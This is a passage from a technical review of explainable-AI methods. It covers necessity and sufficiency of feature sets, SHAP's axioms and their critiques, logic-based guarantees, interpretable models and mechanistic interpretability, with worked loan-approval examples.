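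Mothilal and Tan define an ideal model explanation relative to a set of contexts, which for present purposes are the possible inputs. It is a set of feature values that meets four conditions:

1. **Existence.** At least one possible input has these values and gets this output.
2. **Necessity.** For every possible input that has these values and gets this output, some part of the set is an actual cause of the output.
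3. **Sufficiency.** Every input given these values gets this output, whatever its other features are.
4. **Minimality.** No smaller part of the set meets the first three conditions.

They add that explanations this clean are rare in practice, and illustrate this with the loan rule, in which they say no feature is sufficient. Mothilal and Tan use the same example on their conference poster. The claim is correct for single features, because an applicant with only a regular income scores 0.4, and the bank refuses anyone without a regular income. But the definition applies to sets of features, and two of the pairs are sufficient.

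The pair {a, b}, a regular income and savings, meets all four conditions. Existence holds because the approved applicant has both. Two possible applicants have both, one with a repaid loan and one without. Either would be refused without a regular income, so {a} is a but-for cause for both and necessity holds. They score 0.6 and 0.5, so the bank approves both and sufficiency holds. Neither a nor b is sufficient alone, so the pair is minimal. The same reasoning works for {a, c}. The pair {b, c} fails because an applicant with savings and a repaid loan but no regular income scores only 0.2, and the full set {a, b, c} is not minimal. So the approval has exactly two ideal explanations, which are the two rules that the anchors algorithm could return, and the definition gives no reason to prefer either one.

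An ideal explanation exists for every input, as long as the features can vary independently and the model doesn't give every input the same output. Fixing all the features fixes the output, so some smallest set of features guarantees it. Dropping any feature from that set breaks the guarantee, so the dropped feature decides the outcome under some setting of the other features. That makes it an actual cause as Mothilal and Tan define the term, so the necessity condition adds nothing to sufficiency and minimality. Chockler and Halpern prove a similar theorem for Halpern's definition.

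If only but-for causes count, the necessity condition does have an effect, but the results are odd. Chockler and Halpern imagine three people who can each vote for a candidate or abstain, where one vote is enough to win. If A voted, that seems a good explanation of the win. But if C voted too, removing A's vote changes nothing, so A's vote isn't a but-for cause. The only set that passes is all three votes together. Likewise, an image classifier might recognise a cat from its ears and nose, or from its tail and hind paws, but the but-for version would accept only the combination. This objection doesn't apply to Mothilal and Tan's definition, which allows the other votes to be set to zero. The two loan explanations pass under all of these versions.

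### Sufficient sets and decision-changing sets determine each other

The loan decision has two minimal sufficient sets, {a, b} and {a, c}, and two minimal sets whose change can reverse it, {a} and {b, c}. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again*, proved that either list can be worked out from the other. They call the sufficient sets abductive explanations and the decision-changing sets contrastive explanations.

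Hitting sets link the sufficient sets to the decision-changing sets. A hitting set for a collection contains at least one member of every set in it, and it is minimal if removing any member would make it miss one of those sets. To hit both {a} and {b, c}, a set needs a and either b or c. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {a, b} and {a, c}, which are the two sufficient sets. In the other direction, a alone hits both {a, b} and {a, c}, while a set without a needs both b and c. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {a} and {b, c}, which are the two decision-changing sets.

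A sufficient set must share a feature with every decision-changing set, because otherwise someone could reverse the decision without altering any feature in the sufficient set. Conversely, a set that shares a feature with every decision-changing set must be sufficient. If it weren't, changing some features outside it would reverse the decision, and those features would include a decision-changing set with which it shares nothing. Ignatiev and colleagues derive the theorem from work on diagnosing faults, which *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces to a 1987 paper by Raymond Reiter.

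*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) reports an example from text, though not as an example of duality. A network trained on film reviews wrongly classified "read book forget movie" as positive. Keeping "read", "forget" and "movie" was enough to preserve that classification, and replacing any one of the three with "plate" reversed it. So there was one sufficient set of three words and three decision-changing sets of one word each, as the theorem requires.

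The duality explains part of the disagreement between anchors and counterfactuals. The complete lists of sufficient sets and decision-changing sets contain the same information. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that a feature appears in some sufficient set exactly when it appears in some decision-changing set. The methods look inconsistent because each normally returns one item from its list. But even the complete lists don't describe the whole model. Two of the scoring rules that Fernández-Loría and colleagues compared had the same counterfactual explanations for one case, so by the duality they also had the same sufficient set. Yet the two rules treated another case differently.

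#### Why the complete lists are hard to compute

*Explainability is NOT a Game* notes that when a model fits into a table, as the loan rule does, the time needed to find every set grows only polynomially with the table's size. But the table doubles in size with each additional yes-or-no feature.

Sufficient sets are harder to find than decision-changing ones. A single example of a reversal proves that a set can change the decision, but showing that a set is sufficient means ruling out every reversal. For a single decision tree, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows how to list all the decision-changing sets efficiently, which isn't possible for the sufficient sets. One can instead use the duality to derive sufficient sets from decision-changing ones, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) notes that finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard,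 so no known method stays fast on every case as the problem grows. Modern solvers are still often fast enough in practice.

Ignatiev and colleagues trained medium-sized models, ensembles with 50 decision trees per class, on six datasets and were able to list every minimal sufficient set and every decision-changing set for each case. Loans from the Lending Club website took a tenth of a second each and had about two sets of each kind. The German credit data, a standard collection of 1,000 bank customers, took 17 seconds per customer on average and up to 193 seconds. The average customer had 59 minimal sufficient sets, with an average of 7.5 features in each, and 67 decision-changing sets, with an average of 3.6. If all feature combinations are possible, minimal sufficient sets are ideal explanations, so a typical customer had dozens of ideal explanations, most of them too long to take in easily.

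The general problem remains hard. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reviews results showing that finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-hard even for one decision tree, and harder still for neural networks. It also proves that, for a single decision, no efficient method can get within a guaranteed factor of the smallest set. These tasks become much easier when the explanation only has to hold on average over a dataset, but a loan applicant who asks about their own case needs an explanation of a single decision.

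### Alpha and beta: necessity and sufficiency by degrees

Mothilal and Tan consider ideal explanations impractical for most realistic models, so they replace the all-or-nothing conditions with probabilities, again following Halpern. For a set of features S with values s and an output y*, they define

$$\alpha = \Pr(x_S = s \text{ is a cause of } y^* \mid x_S = s,\; y = y^*), \qquad \beta = \Pr(y = y^* \mid x_S \leftarrow s).$$

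Alpha, the measure of necessity, is the share of inputs with these values and this output for which the values are a cause of the output. Beta, the measure of sufficiency, is the share of inputs that get the output when the features in S are set to s and the others vary. The arrow means that the features are set in this way. For counterfactuals, Mothilal and Tan use a narrower alpha. They change only the features in S, keep the person's other features the same, and count how often the output changes.

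Their second example has two features, p and q, which can each take any value from 0 to 1. The rule is to approve an applicant if 0.45p + 0.1q is at least 0.5. This applicant has p = q = 1, for a score of 0.55. Assume that each feature is uniformly distributed.

The necessity of p is the probability that a random p leads to rejection when q stays at 1. Since q then contributes 0.1, approval requires 0.45p ≥ 0.4, or p ≥ 8/9, and a random p falls below that with probability 8/9, or about 0.89. For the necessity of q, p stays at 1. Approval then requires 0.1q ≥ 0.05, or q ≥ 0.5, and a random q falls below that half the time. Sufficiency uses the same two cut-offs. The sufficiency of p is 1/2, because a random q leads to approval half the time when p is fixed at 1. The sufficiency of q is only 1/9, because a random p leads to approval 1/9 of the time when q is fixed at 1.

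| Feature | Necessity (α) | Sufficiency (β) |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| q | 0.50 | 0.11 |

Without q, the applicant would lose the loan half the time, but having q does little to guarantee approval. Neither feature is fully sufficient on its own, so the only ideal explanation is {p, q}, the entire input. That explanation is correct but uninformative to the applicant, which is a good reason to measure degrees of necessity and sufficiency.

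The necessity of p and the sufficiency of q add up to 1, as do the necessity of q and the sufficiency of p. In the first pair, this is because both figures come from keeping q at 1 and drawing p at random. More generally, under the definitions that Bassan and colleagues use, the necessity of any set of features is 1 minus the sufficiency of all the other features together. This restates the hitting-set duality in terms of probabilities.

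A sufficiency figure means little without the base rate, the share of all inputs that get the output anyway. Only 1 in 36 random applicants gets approval in this example, so even q's 0.11 is four times the base rate. Chockler and Halpern describe the opposite case, in which brain tumours are so rare that almost every scan gets the verdict "no tumour", making almost any pixel nearly sufficient for it. They suggest counting only scans of patients whom doctors suspect of having a tumour, and requiring both alpha and beta to be very close to 1. Halpern's definition lets users restrict the contexts this way, whereas Chockler and Halpern read Mothilal and Tan's version as covering all possible images.

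### Competing measures

Other researchers measure necessity and sufficiency differently. Watson and colleagues define the sufficiency of a condition as the share of inputs meeting it that get the output, and its necessity as the share of inputs with the output that meet the condition. Statisticians call these quantities precision and recall. In *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021) base their scores on Judea Pearl's causal theory. Their sufficiency score is the probability that someone who lacks a feature and was refused would have been approved with it. Their necessity score is the probability that someone who has the feature and was approved would have been refused without it. A third score is the probability that a person would be approved with the feature and refused without it.

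The loan example shows how much these definitions differ. The figures below treat all eight possible applicants as equally likely. The repaid loan gets the same values as savings.

| What the measure counts | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity: approved applicants with the feature who would lose the loan without it | 1 | 1/2 |
| Necessity as recall: approved applicants who have the feature | 1 | 2/3 |
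| Sufficiency as precision: applicants with the feature who get approval | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Causal sufficiency: refused applicants without the feature who would get approval with it | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| Both at once: applicants for whom the feature decides the outcome | 3/4 | 1/4 |

The first row gives Mothilal and Tan's alpha with but-for causes, which is also Galhotra and colleagues' necessity score. For the approved applicant alone, with every other feature unchanged, the same alpha would be 1 for income and 0 for savings. Savings therefore score from 0 to 2/3 for necessity, depending on which applicants the measure counts. I don't think any of these figures is wrong, but a bank that reported "the necessity of savings" without defining it would tell its customers very little.

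Watson and colleagues also designed an algorithm, LENS, that returns every minimal set above a chosen level of sufficiency and calculates how much of the outcome the sets cover together. For the loan, it would return {a, b} and {a, c}. Each has a sufficiency of 1 and covers two of the three approved applicants, and together they cover all three. This wider coverage is a reason to report both explanations, which the definition of an ideal explanation does not provide. On 100 cases from the German credit data, LENS always met the required precision of 0.9, while the anchors algorithm missed it in 14% of cases. However, LENS checks every subset of features, so the number of features must be fairly small.

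*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) combines the two properties into a single quantity to minimise. Let f(x) be the model's output, f_S(x) its average output when only the features in S keep their values, and f_∅ its average output when none do. With absolute differences as the measure of distance and S̄ for the features outside S, the combined gap is

$$\Delta(S) = w\,\big|f(x) - f_S(x)\big| + (1 - w)\,\big|f_{\bar S}(x) - f_\emptyset\big|.$$

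The first term is small if S alone nearly reproduces the output, which is sufficiency. The second is small if the model returns to its average output when S is removed, which is a stricter form of necessity than requiring the decision to reverse. The user chooses the weight w and the largest allowed size of S. For the loan decision, with approval counted as 1, f_∅ is 3/8. The set {a, b} has a sufficiency gap of 0 and a necessity gap of 1/8, because the repaid loan alone still gives an approval rate of 1/2. With equal weights, the combined gap is 1/16. The set {a, c} has the same combined gap, and {b, c} has a much larger one, 7/16. So if the limit is two features, combining sufficiency and necessity into one number still doesn't produce a single best explanation.

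### Do counterfactuals track necessity and attributions sufficiency?

Mothilal and Tan conclude that counterfactuals and attributions such as LIME and SHAP are complementary, because counterfactuals capture necessity and attributions capture sufficiency. They are mostly right about counterfactuals. A counterfactual with the fewest possible changes identifies a but-for cause, although a single counterfactual doesn't show how often other changes to the same features would also reverse the decision. Watson and colleagues describe the search for counterfactuals as a search for changes that are sufficient for the opposite outcome. The two descriptions are compatible, since a change that is sufficient to turn an approval into a refusal shows that the original values were necessary for the approval.

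The attribution half of the argument is weaker. Mothilal and Tan argue that LIME estimates a difference in sufficiency, which is the approval rate with a feature minus the rate without it. This holds in the loan example if LIME counts all eight applicants equally. With a very narrow neighbourhood, however, LIME approximates necessity instead, because its feature weights approach 1, 0 and 0, the but-for necessities for this applicant.

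SHAP mixes the two even in Mothilal and Tan's own second example. There are only two orders in which p and q can get their values. When p comes first, its contribution is its sufficiency minus the base rate, or 0.50 − 0.03. When p comes last, its contribution is the gap between certain approval and the approval rate with only q fixed, which is the necessity of p, 0.89. The Shapley value is the average:

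$$\phi_p = \tfrac{1}{2}(\beta_p - \beta_\emptyset) + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_p = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.50 - 0.03) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.89) \approx 0.68.$$

Here β_∅ is the base rate. The same calculation for q gives 0.29. Mothilal and Tan report SHAP scores of 0.69 and 0.28 with the training data as the baseline, so the formula matches the software's output. For both features, more of the score comes from necessity than from sufficiency. With more features, the first and last positions make up a smaller share of the average, and the rest comes from adding the feature to partly filled sets, which measures neither necessity nor sufficiency alone.

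Their other SHAP result for this example shows how sensitive SHAP scores can be to the baseline. With the median applicant as the baseline, SHAP gave p a score of 1 and q a score of 0. The median of each feature is about 0.5, and an applicant with p = 1 and q = 0.5 scores exactly 0.5, which is the threshold. If the baseline value of q were slightly lower, p alone would no longer be enough to reach the threshold, and each feature would get a SHAP score of 0.5.

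The experimental evidence is mixed too. In Mothilal and Tan's tests, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest were often neither necessary nor sufficient. Ignatiev and colleagues studied two tree-based models of handwritten digits, one that separated real images from computer-generated ones and one that separated 3s from 5s. For each image, they took the pixels in the 100 smallest sets that could change the model's decision and compared them with an equal number of top SHAP pixels. The overlap averaged 40% for the first model and 60% for the second, compared with less than 10% expected by chance. If SHAP tracked only sufficiency, it would probably have found fewer of these decision-changing pixels.

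*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* reports contrary evidence. On 20 brain scans in which a network had detected bleeding, common attribution methods, including integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, found small sufficient regions but no necessary ones. The results differ largely because the definitions do. Changing one pixel can be enough to reverse a decision about a digit, but here a region counted as necessary only if hiding it left the model with no more information than an average image. The sufficient regions in the scans contained one or two bleeds but never all of them, while the necessary regions included at least part of every bleed. This is what the duality would suggest, because if any one bleed is enough for the verdict, removing the verdict requires hiding part of every bleed.

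### The assumption that features vary independently

All the loan figures so far depend on the assumption that any feature can change while the others stay the same. Mothilal and Tan make this assumption explicitly and leave dependent features to future work. Bassan and colleagues describe it as widely adopted, and Watson and colleagues call it a strong assumption.

Causal relations between features can change how many ideal explanations there are. Suppose a regular income allows people to save, so that everyone with a regular income has savings and nobody else does. Giving someone a regular income then also gives them savings, and the two together are enough for approval. Income alone becomes sufficient, and {a} replaces {a, b} and {a, c} as the only ideal explanation, although the bank's formula hasn't changed. If income and savings go together only because both come from having rich parents,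 giving someone a regular income doesn't give them savings, and the two pairs remain. The bank's records could look the same in both cases, so data on who has what can't show which explanation is right.

To deal with this, Galhotra and colleagues ask the user for a causal diagram, which records which features influence which. Their system, LEWIS, doesn't need the exact strength of each influence. With a suitable diagram, it can calculate upper and lower bounds on its scores from past data, and exact values if raising a feature never hurts an applicant. In one of their examples, a customer named Irrfan has a necessity score of 53% for credit history, which is the probability that he would have been refused the loan if his history had been worse.

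The usual defence of treating features as independent is that an explanation of the model needn't describe the world. A programmer can feed the model any combination of values, including ones that no real applicant has. Galhotra and colleagues object that this misses features that affect the output through other features. They cite a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of an online shop that set prices by how close customers lived to competitors' stores. Poorer customers tended to live further from those stores and paid more, but changing the formula's inputs one at a time wouldn't reveal that income mattered, because income wasn't one of them.

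Watson and colleagues dispute the stronger claim, which they attribute to Galhotra and colleagues, that non-causal uses of necessity and sufficiency are "incorrect and misleading". Their framework allows both causal and non-causal uses, and they show how the choice affects the list of suggested changes for a 23-year-old man whom a credit model has turned down. If features vary independently, a change of age appears only in combination with another change, such as being 65 and owning a home. Under an illustrative causal diagram in which age affects the other features, being 24 appears by itself. The example set the required level of sufficiency at zero, so neither list guarantees him a loan. The independent version still describes the credit model fairly, but only the causal version accounts for what else would change in his life as he got older.

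## Proposals for one best method, and the objections to them

Mothilal and Tan's definition allows two ideal explanations for the loan approval and gives no way to choose between them. Other researchers have made stronger claims for particular approaches. SHAP's inventors argued that only one attribution method has the right mathematical properties. Researchers who work with formal logic want explanations with a guarantee, while some critics of explainers prefer models simple enough to read. Others hope that researchers will work out what happens inside a neural network, which might make separate explainers unnecessary.

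### The axioms behind SHAP

Lundberg and Lee noticed that SHAP, LIME and several older methods all return a starting value φ₀ and one number φᵢ for each feature. They listed three properties that these numbers should have. Let v(S) again be the model's output when only the features in S are present, with φ₀ = v(∅).

1. **Local accuracy.** The starting value and the attributions add up to the model's output for this input.
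2. **Missingness.** A feature that is missing from the input gets an attribution of 0.
3. **Consistency.** If a feature makes at least as large a difference in a second model as in the first, whichever other features are present, its attribution for the second model is at least as large.

In symbols, consistency requires that

$$v'(S \cup \{i\}) - v'(S) \geq v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \;\text{ for every } S \quad\Rightarrow\quad \phi'_i \geq \phi_i.$$

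Their theorem states that only Shapley values have all three properties, so every other method of this form must violate at least one. LIME does so in the loan example. When all eight applicants count equally, its weights for the decision add up to 1.25, although the output rises only from 0 to 1. The Shapley values add up to exactly 1. An argument from axioms is attractive because users can accept SHAP without studying its formula, as long as the properties seem reasonable.

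The theorem needs a small correction. Lundberg and Lee took it from a 1985 result in game theory that also requires symmetry, meaning that two features which always make the same difference get the same attribution. They believed that consistency made symmetry redundant. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, shows that it does not. Suppose a rule always adds income first, then savings, then the repaid loan, and credits each feature with the difference it makes. This rule has all three properties, yet it gives savings all the credit for the loan approval and the repaid loan none, although the two are interchangeable in the bank's formula. Adding symmetry as a fourth axiom rules this out and makes the theorem true.

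Shapley's original axioms include additivity, which requires the values for the sum of two games to equal the sum of the values for each game. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, argue that additivity suits models that add up their inputs but not models that multiply them. Suppose a model multiplies three independent features, each with an average of 0. For inputs of 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20 and every feature gets 20/3. This equal split is defensible because replacing any input with its average reduces the output to 0. But it hides that raising the first input by one would double the output, while raising the last by one would add only a tenth.

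#### What counts as a missing feature

A more serious objection is that the theorem takes the value function v as given. Most models can't run with a feature missing, so SHAP has to put something in its place. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the many ways of doing this make the uniqueness result meaningless. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still states the theorem with three axioms, but acknowledges that the choice of v is open and affects the results.

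Two common alternatives to choosing a baseline use data about other people. The conditional method averages the model's output over people who share the known values. The interventional method keeps the known values and draws the rest from the whole population, even if the resulting combination never occurs in reality.

Sundararajan and Najmi show that the conditional method can give a non-zero attribution to a feature the model ignores. Their example model has two inputs, x and y, but returns y² regardless of x. Almost all the data are split equally between (x, y) = (1, 1) and (1, 2), so the average output is about 2.5. They explain the output of 25 for a very rare case, (5, 5). Anyone who learns that x = 5 can infer that y = 5 and the output is 25. Learning y gives the same information, so the two features share the increase of 22.5 equally, and x gets 11.25. The same problem occurred with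 a model trained on data from 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of its ten features, but the conditional method also gave non-zero attributions to the other seven.

Some auditors would want an unused feature like x to get credit. A lender's model might use postcodes that closely track race without using race directly. A conditional attribution can reveal this connection, but the interventional method would miss it because it never credits an unused feature. The interventional method also relies on how the model behaves on impossible inputs, which training never covered. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who exploited this by building models that discriminated against real people but did not discriminate in the artificial cases that SHAP used, so the explanations looked fair. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) constructs a model whose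 output depends on a feature, even though that feature's interventional SHAP value is 0 for every possible case in the data.

The conditional method is also sensitive to duplicate features. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has both a regular income and savings. Half of applicants have a regular income, half have savings, and the two are independent. For an approved applicant, income and savings each get an attribution of 3/8. Now suppose the bank records savings twice, under two names. Kumar and colleagues' formulas then give income 5/12 and each savings feature 1/6. Income now outweighs the two savings features combined, although no applicant's decision has changed.

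Researchers haven't settled on either the conditional or the interventional version of Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reported in February that the conditional version had "become standard". In November, Günther and colleagues chose the interventional version and called it "widely used". Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that the most important feature, and even the sign of its attribution, can also depend on whether SHAP explains a probability, its log-odds or the final decision.

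Sundararajan and Najmi prefer Baseline Shapley, for which they prove a separate uniqueness theorem. The method assigns 0 to features the model doesn't use, but users still have to choose a baseline, and the theorem doesn't help them do that. It does give them a good reason to use this formula once they have chosen one.

### When SHAP ranks an irrelevant feature first

In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) compared the SHAP software's feature rankings with those from exact Shapley values and found that they almost never matched. They also found that even exact Shapley values can give an irrelevant feature a higher score than a relevant one, where a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set.

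An example from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, needs only two features:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |

The input to explain is x₁ = x₂ = 1. When x₁ = 1, the output is 1 whatever x₂ is, so x₁ is sufficient and x₂ is irrelevant. If all four rows are equally likely, the average output is 3/4. Fixing x₁ first raises the average from 3/4 to 1, while fixing it after x₂ lowers it from 5/4 to 1. These effects cancel out, so x₁ gets a Shapley value of 0. Fixing x₂ first raises the average from 3/4 to 5/4, and fixing it second changes nothing, so x₂ gets 1/4. Using the bottom row as a baseline instead still gives x₂ the larger value, with 1 for x₂ and 1/2 for x₁.

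*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that yes-or-no models with arbitrarily many features can have the same problem. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) examines two published decision trees, one that diagnoses a disease from symptoms and one that judges whether fruit is ripe. At least one irrelevant feature scored higher than a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible patients and 82 of the 486 possible fruits. Cases meet this criterion fairly easily, since one very weak relevant feature is enough, and the calculation treats common and rare cases as equally likely.

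The best defence of SHAP is that it measures how expectations change as information arrives. Learning that x₂ = 1 raises the expected output when x₁ is unknown, so a non-zero value for x₂ is correct in that sense. Huang and Marques-Silva reject this defence because they can't see how such a number could avoid misleading someone who wants to know what mattered for the prediction. The example doesn't show an error in the Shapley calculation, but it shows that "importance" is a poor name for the result. The defence also weakens the case for SHAP as a universal method, since anyone who makes it has to accept that SHAP doesn't answer the question about sufficiency.

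Other defenders of SHAP appeal to experience, citing its contributions to scientific discoveries and the more than 34,000 citations that Lundberg and Lee's paper had by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues quote these researchers and reply that popularity can't establish rigour. *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* reports more modestly that SHAP and other methods usually gave a coherent picture of a model, but describes these examples as anecdotal. This supports continuing to use SHAP for exploration, but hardly for telling a refused applicant what to change. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with the output 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone with x = 1 has the highest possible output and a Shapley value of +2. They might infer that increasing x would help, but any change would lower the output.

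#### A repair that keeps Shapley's formula

In *The Explanation Game* (2025), the critics propose keeping the Shapley formula but replacing v with a function that equals 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the output and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, x₁ then gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. In the loan example, the scores are again 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, because the sufficient sets are exactly those that win approval from an all-zero baseline.

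The corrected score can be identical for two rules that had different Shapley values. One of Fernández-Loría and colleagues' examples was a rule under which A₃ could reverse the decision but had a Shapley value of 0. The corrected score gives A₃ 1/3, which is an improvement. But it also gives 1/3 to A₁ and A₂, and these are the same scores it gives for the rule that requires all three features.

Corrected scores are also hard to compute. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) points out that even deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard for very simple kinds of model. So a score that gives 0 to all the irrelevant features and no others cannot be quick to compute in general, unless the conjecture that P ≠ NP is false.

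Létoffé and colleagues get around this by sampling. On average, their software, nuSHAP, took under five seconds per case for tables of data and 49 seconds for a neural network that recognises handwritten digits, for which SHAP took 281. They report "essentially no correlation" between the two methods' rankings, but their results are mixed. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top few features, average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises and about 0 for the digits.

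### Explanations with a logical guarantee

If sufficiency is what matters, an obvious alternative to scores is to report a sufficient set of features. Unlike an anchor, which allows exceptions, such a set guarantees the output. The guarantee has a clear meaning and can be checked against the model. If one were available for an aircraft controller or a medical device, it is hard to see why anyone would accept less.

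One difficulty is that there can be many guarantees. For a patient in the disease tree, Huang and Marques-Silva found four minimal sufficient sets:

- petechiae (small red or purple spots on the skin)
- age over five and neck stiffness
- age over five and no vomiting
- age over five, living in an urban area, seizures and a headache

Any of these is enough for the tree's diagnosis. A doctor would probably prefer the single symptom, and choosing the smallest set is a sensible general rule. But the loan approval has two smallest sets, and the bank customers in Ignatiev and colleagues' study typically had dozens of minimal sets, most of them long. A guarantee that long isn't much use for explaining a decision to a customer. Allowing exceptions would shorten it but give up its main advantage over anchors.

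These explanations are long partly because a standard guarantee has to hold for every combination of feature values, including impossible ones such as a four-year-old with thirty years of employment. Excluding impossible combinations can shorten the explanations, but someone has to specify them, and if a possible combination is excluded by mistake, the guarantee may not hold for it.

How much computation one guarantee takes depends heavily on the model. Létoffé and colleagues report fast algorithms for several families of models, but for others, finding even one minimal sufficient set is hard. For complex models, including their digit network, they check sufficiency only against a sample of cases, which makes the calculation feasible but the guarantee much weaker.

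The loan table shows how much weaker a guarantee is when it covers only a sample. Suppose the sample contains every applicant except (1, 0, 0), who has a regular income but neither savings nor a repaid loan. The other three applicants with a regular income all get approval, so the method reports that income alone is sufficient, even though the model would refuse the missing applicant.

Even researchers who favour guarantees now also want scores. *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes several attempts to turn sufficient sets into measures of feature importance and predicts more. Someone who receives dozens of sets will understandably want to know which features keep recurring. These attempts suggest that a sufficient set doesn't meet every need.

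### Models simple enough to need no explainer

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rely on interpretable models from the start. An explanation that matched a complicated model everywhere would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She warned that post hoc explanations can be "misleading and often wrong", a phrase quoted by Günther and colleagues. A short scoring formula or a small decision tree avoids this problem because people can read the model itself.

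Günther and colleagues give this position theoretical support. They conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for every input only if it is simple. In their framework, SHAP and anchors are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited size but become informative when the trees are shallow. If they are right, post hoc explainers work best on simple models, which are the easiest to understand without them.

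The usual objection is that simple models are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee took this view in 2017, noting that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large datasets. Rudin disputes it for tabular data with meaningful features, such as credit histories, where she sees little difference in accuracy between simple and complex models. Her argument is strong for lenders, but it doesn't extend to language models or systems that work from raw images, where no small formula comes close to the accuracy of a complex model.

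Users also have different questions about a transparent model, and seeing the model doesn't answer all of them. Zhong observes that a refused loan applicant wants to know why the bank refused, whether the decision was fair and what they could change. Suppose the applicant has savings and a repaid loan but no regular income, and the bank publishes its formula. The formula shows that nobody without a regular income can get a loan. It doesn't show whether this rule mostly excludes people who care for relatives, which would require data about the applicants, or whether this person could find steady work. An engineer might want to know how often savings make a difference. Savings matter only for applicants with a regular income and no repaid loan, so the answer depends on how many such applicants there are.

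The formula can settle disputes about what the model computes, which is a large advantage. Any applicant can check an explanation by doing the calculation. But someone still has to decide which calculation to do, and it can be hard even when the model is easy to read, as with finding a decision tree's smallest sufficient set.

Seeing a model doesn't always help people use it well, either. Kumar and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which people could predict the output of a clear model with few features more accurately, but were no better at following its advice when that would have helped them. They were also worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information. The experiment undermines the assumption that showing people a model's formula is enough to explain it, though it doesn't count against transparent models in general.

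### A full account of the network's internal workings

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal parts of a trained neural network to try to work out the algorithm it has learned. Its supporters can accept most of the objections to SHAP, since those concern methods that treat the model as a black box. If researchers knew the algorithm, they could in principle derive feature contributions, guarantees and counterfactuals from it, and predict how the network would behave in untested situations.

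In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. They approximated its internal calculations with more readable components and traced how these influenced one another. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found an intermediate step representing Texas, and they could change the answer by replacing Texas with another state at that step. An attribution method that only scored the words of the question would have missed this step.

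The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. These results come from one model and the tools of early 2025, so later tools could achieve more.

However, better tools might not produce a single account. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to list every candidate explanation of how they performed a simple logical task. Several different parts of a network could reproduce its behaviour, and a single part could have several interpretations. Different algorithms also matched the same network equally well under the field's usual tests. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in language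 models. A popular tool for splitting a network's activity into concepts might return one unit for Einstein, which further analysis could split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", and neither level of detail is obviously the correct one.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. That standard seems reasonable for an engineer, who can use any explanation that works. It is less reassuring for a regulator who wants to know the real reason for a decision, because two explanations could pass the same tests and give different reasons.

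Some people don't need to know how a model works internally. One bank might compute 0.4a + 0.1b + 0.1c and compare it with 0.5, while another checks directly for a regular income together with savings or a repaid loan. Accurate descriptions of the two mechanisms would differ, but each of the eight possible applicants would get the same decision from either bank and could change it in the same ways.

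### What each proposal would have to show

Shapley values could be ideal for every purpose only if a theorem fixed both the formula and the treatment of missing features. Sundararajan and Najmi's example of an input the model doesn't use makes this look impossible. An auditor searching for a proxy needs that input to have a non-zero value, but an engineer checking which inputs the model uses needs its value to be 0.

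Supporters of logical guarantees would need a way to choose one sufficient set that suits every listener, and to compute it for large networks without relying on samples. They would also have to show that nobody needs to know how much a feature changed the score, or supply that figure separately.

To be the one best explanation method, a transparent model would have to match the best complex models on text and images as well as on tabular data. Tests with real users would then have to show that applicants, engineers and auditors could all get correct answers to their own questions from the model alone.

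Mechanistic interpretability would have to meet the most conditions to qualify as the one best method. Researchers would need an account of the whole network and evidence that rival accounts agreed on the questions that mattered. Since no applicant could read such an account, researchers would also need a tool to turn it into a short answer. That tool would be another explanation method, and its designers would have to decide which question it should answer.

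## Proofs that one method cannot serve every purpose

Most objections to SHAP and its rivals rest on small examples, so a better method might avoid them. Between 2022 and 2024, three groups of researchers published proofs that limit what a better method could achieve. Each proof depends on assumptions, and people who cite the theorems sometimes claim more than the proofs support.

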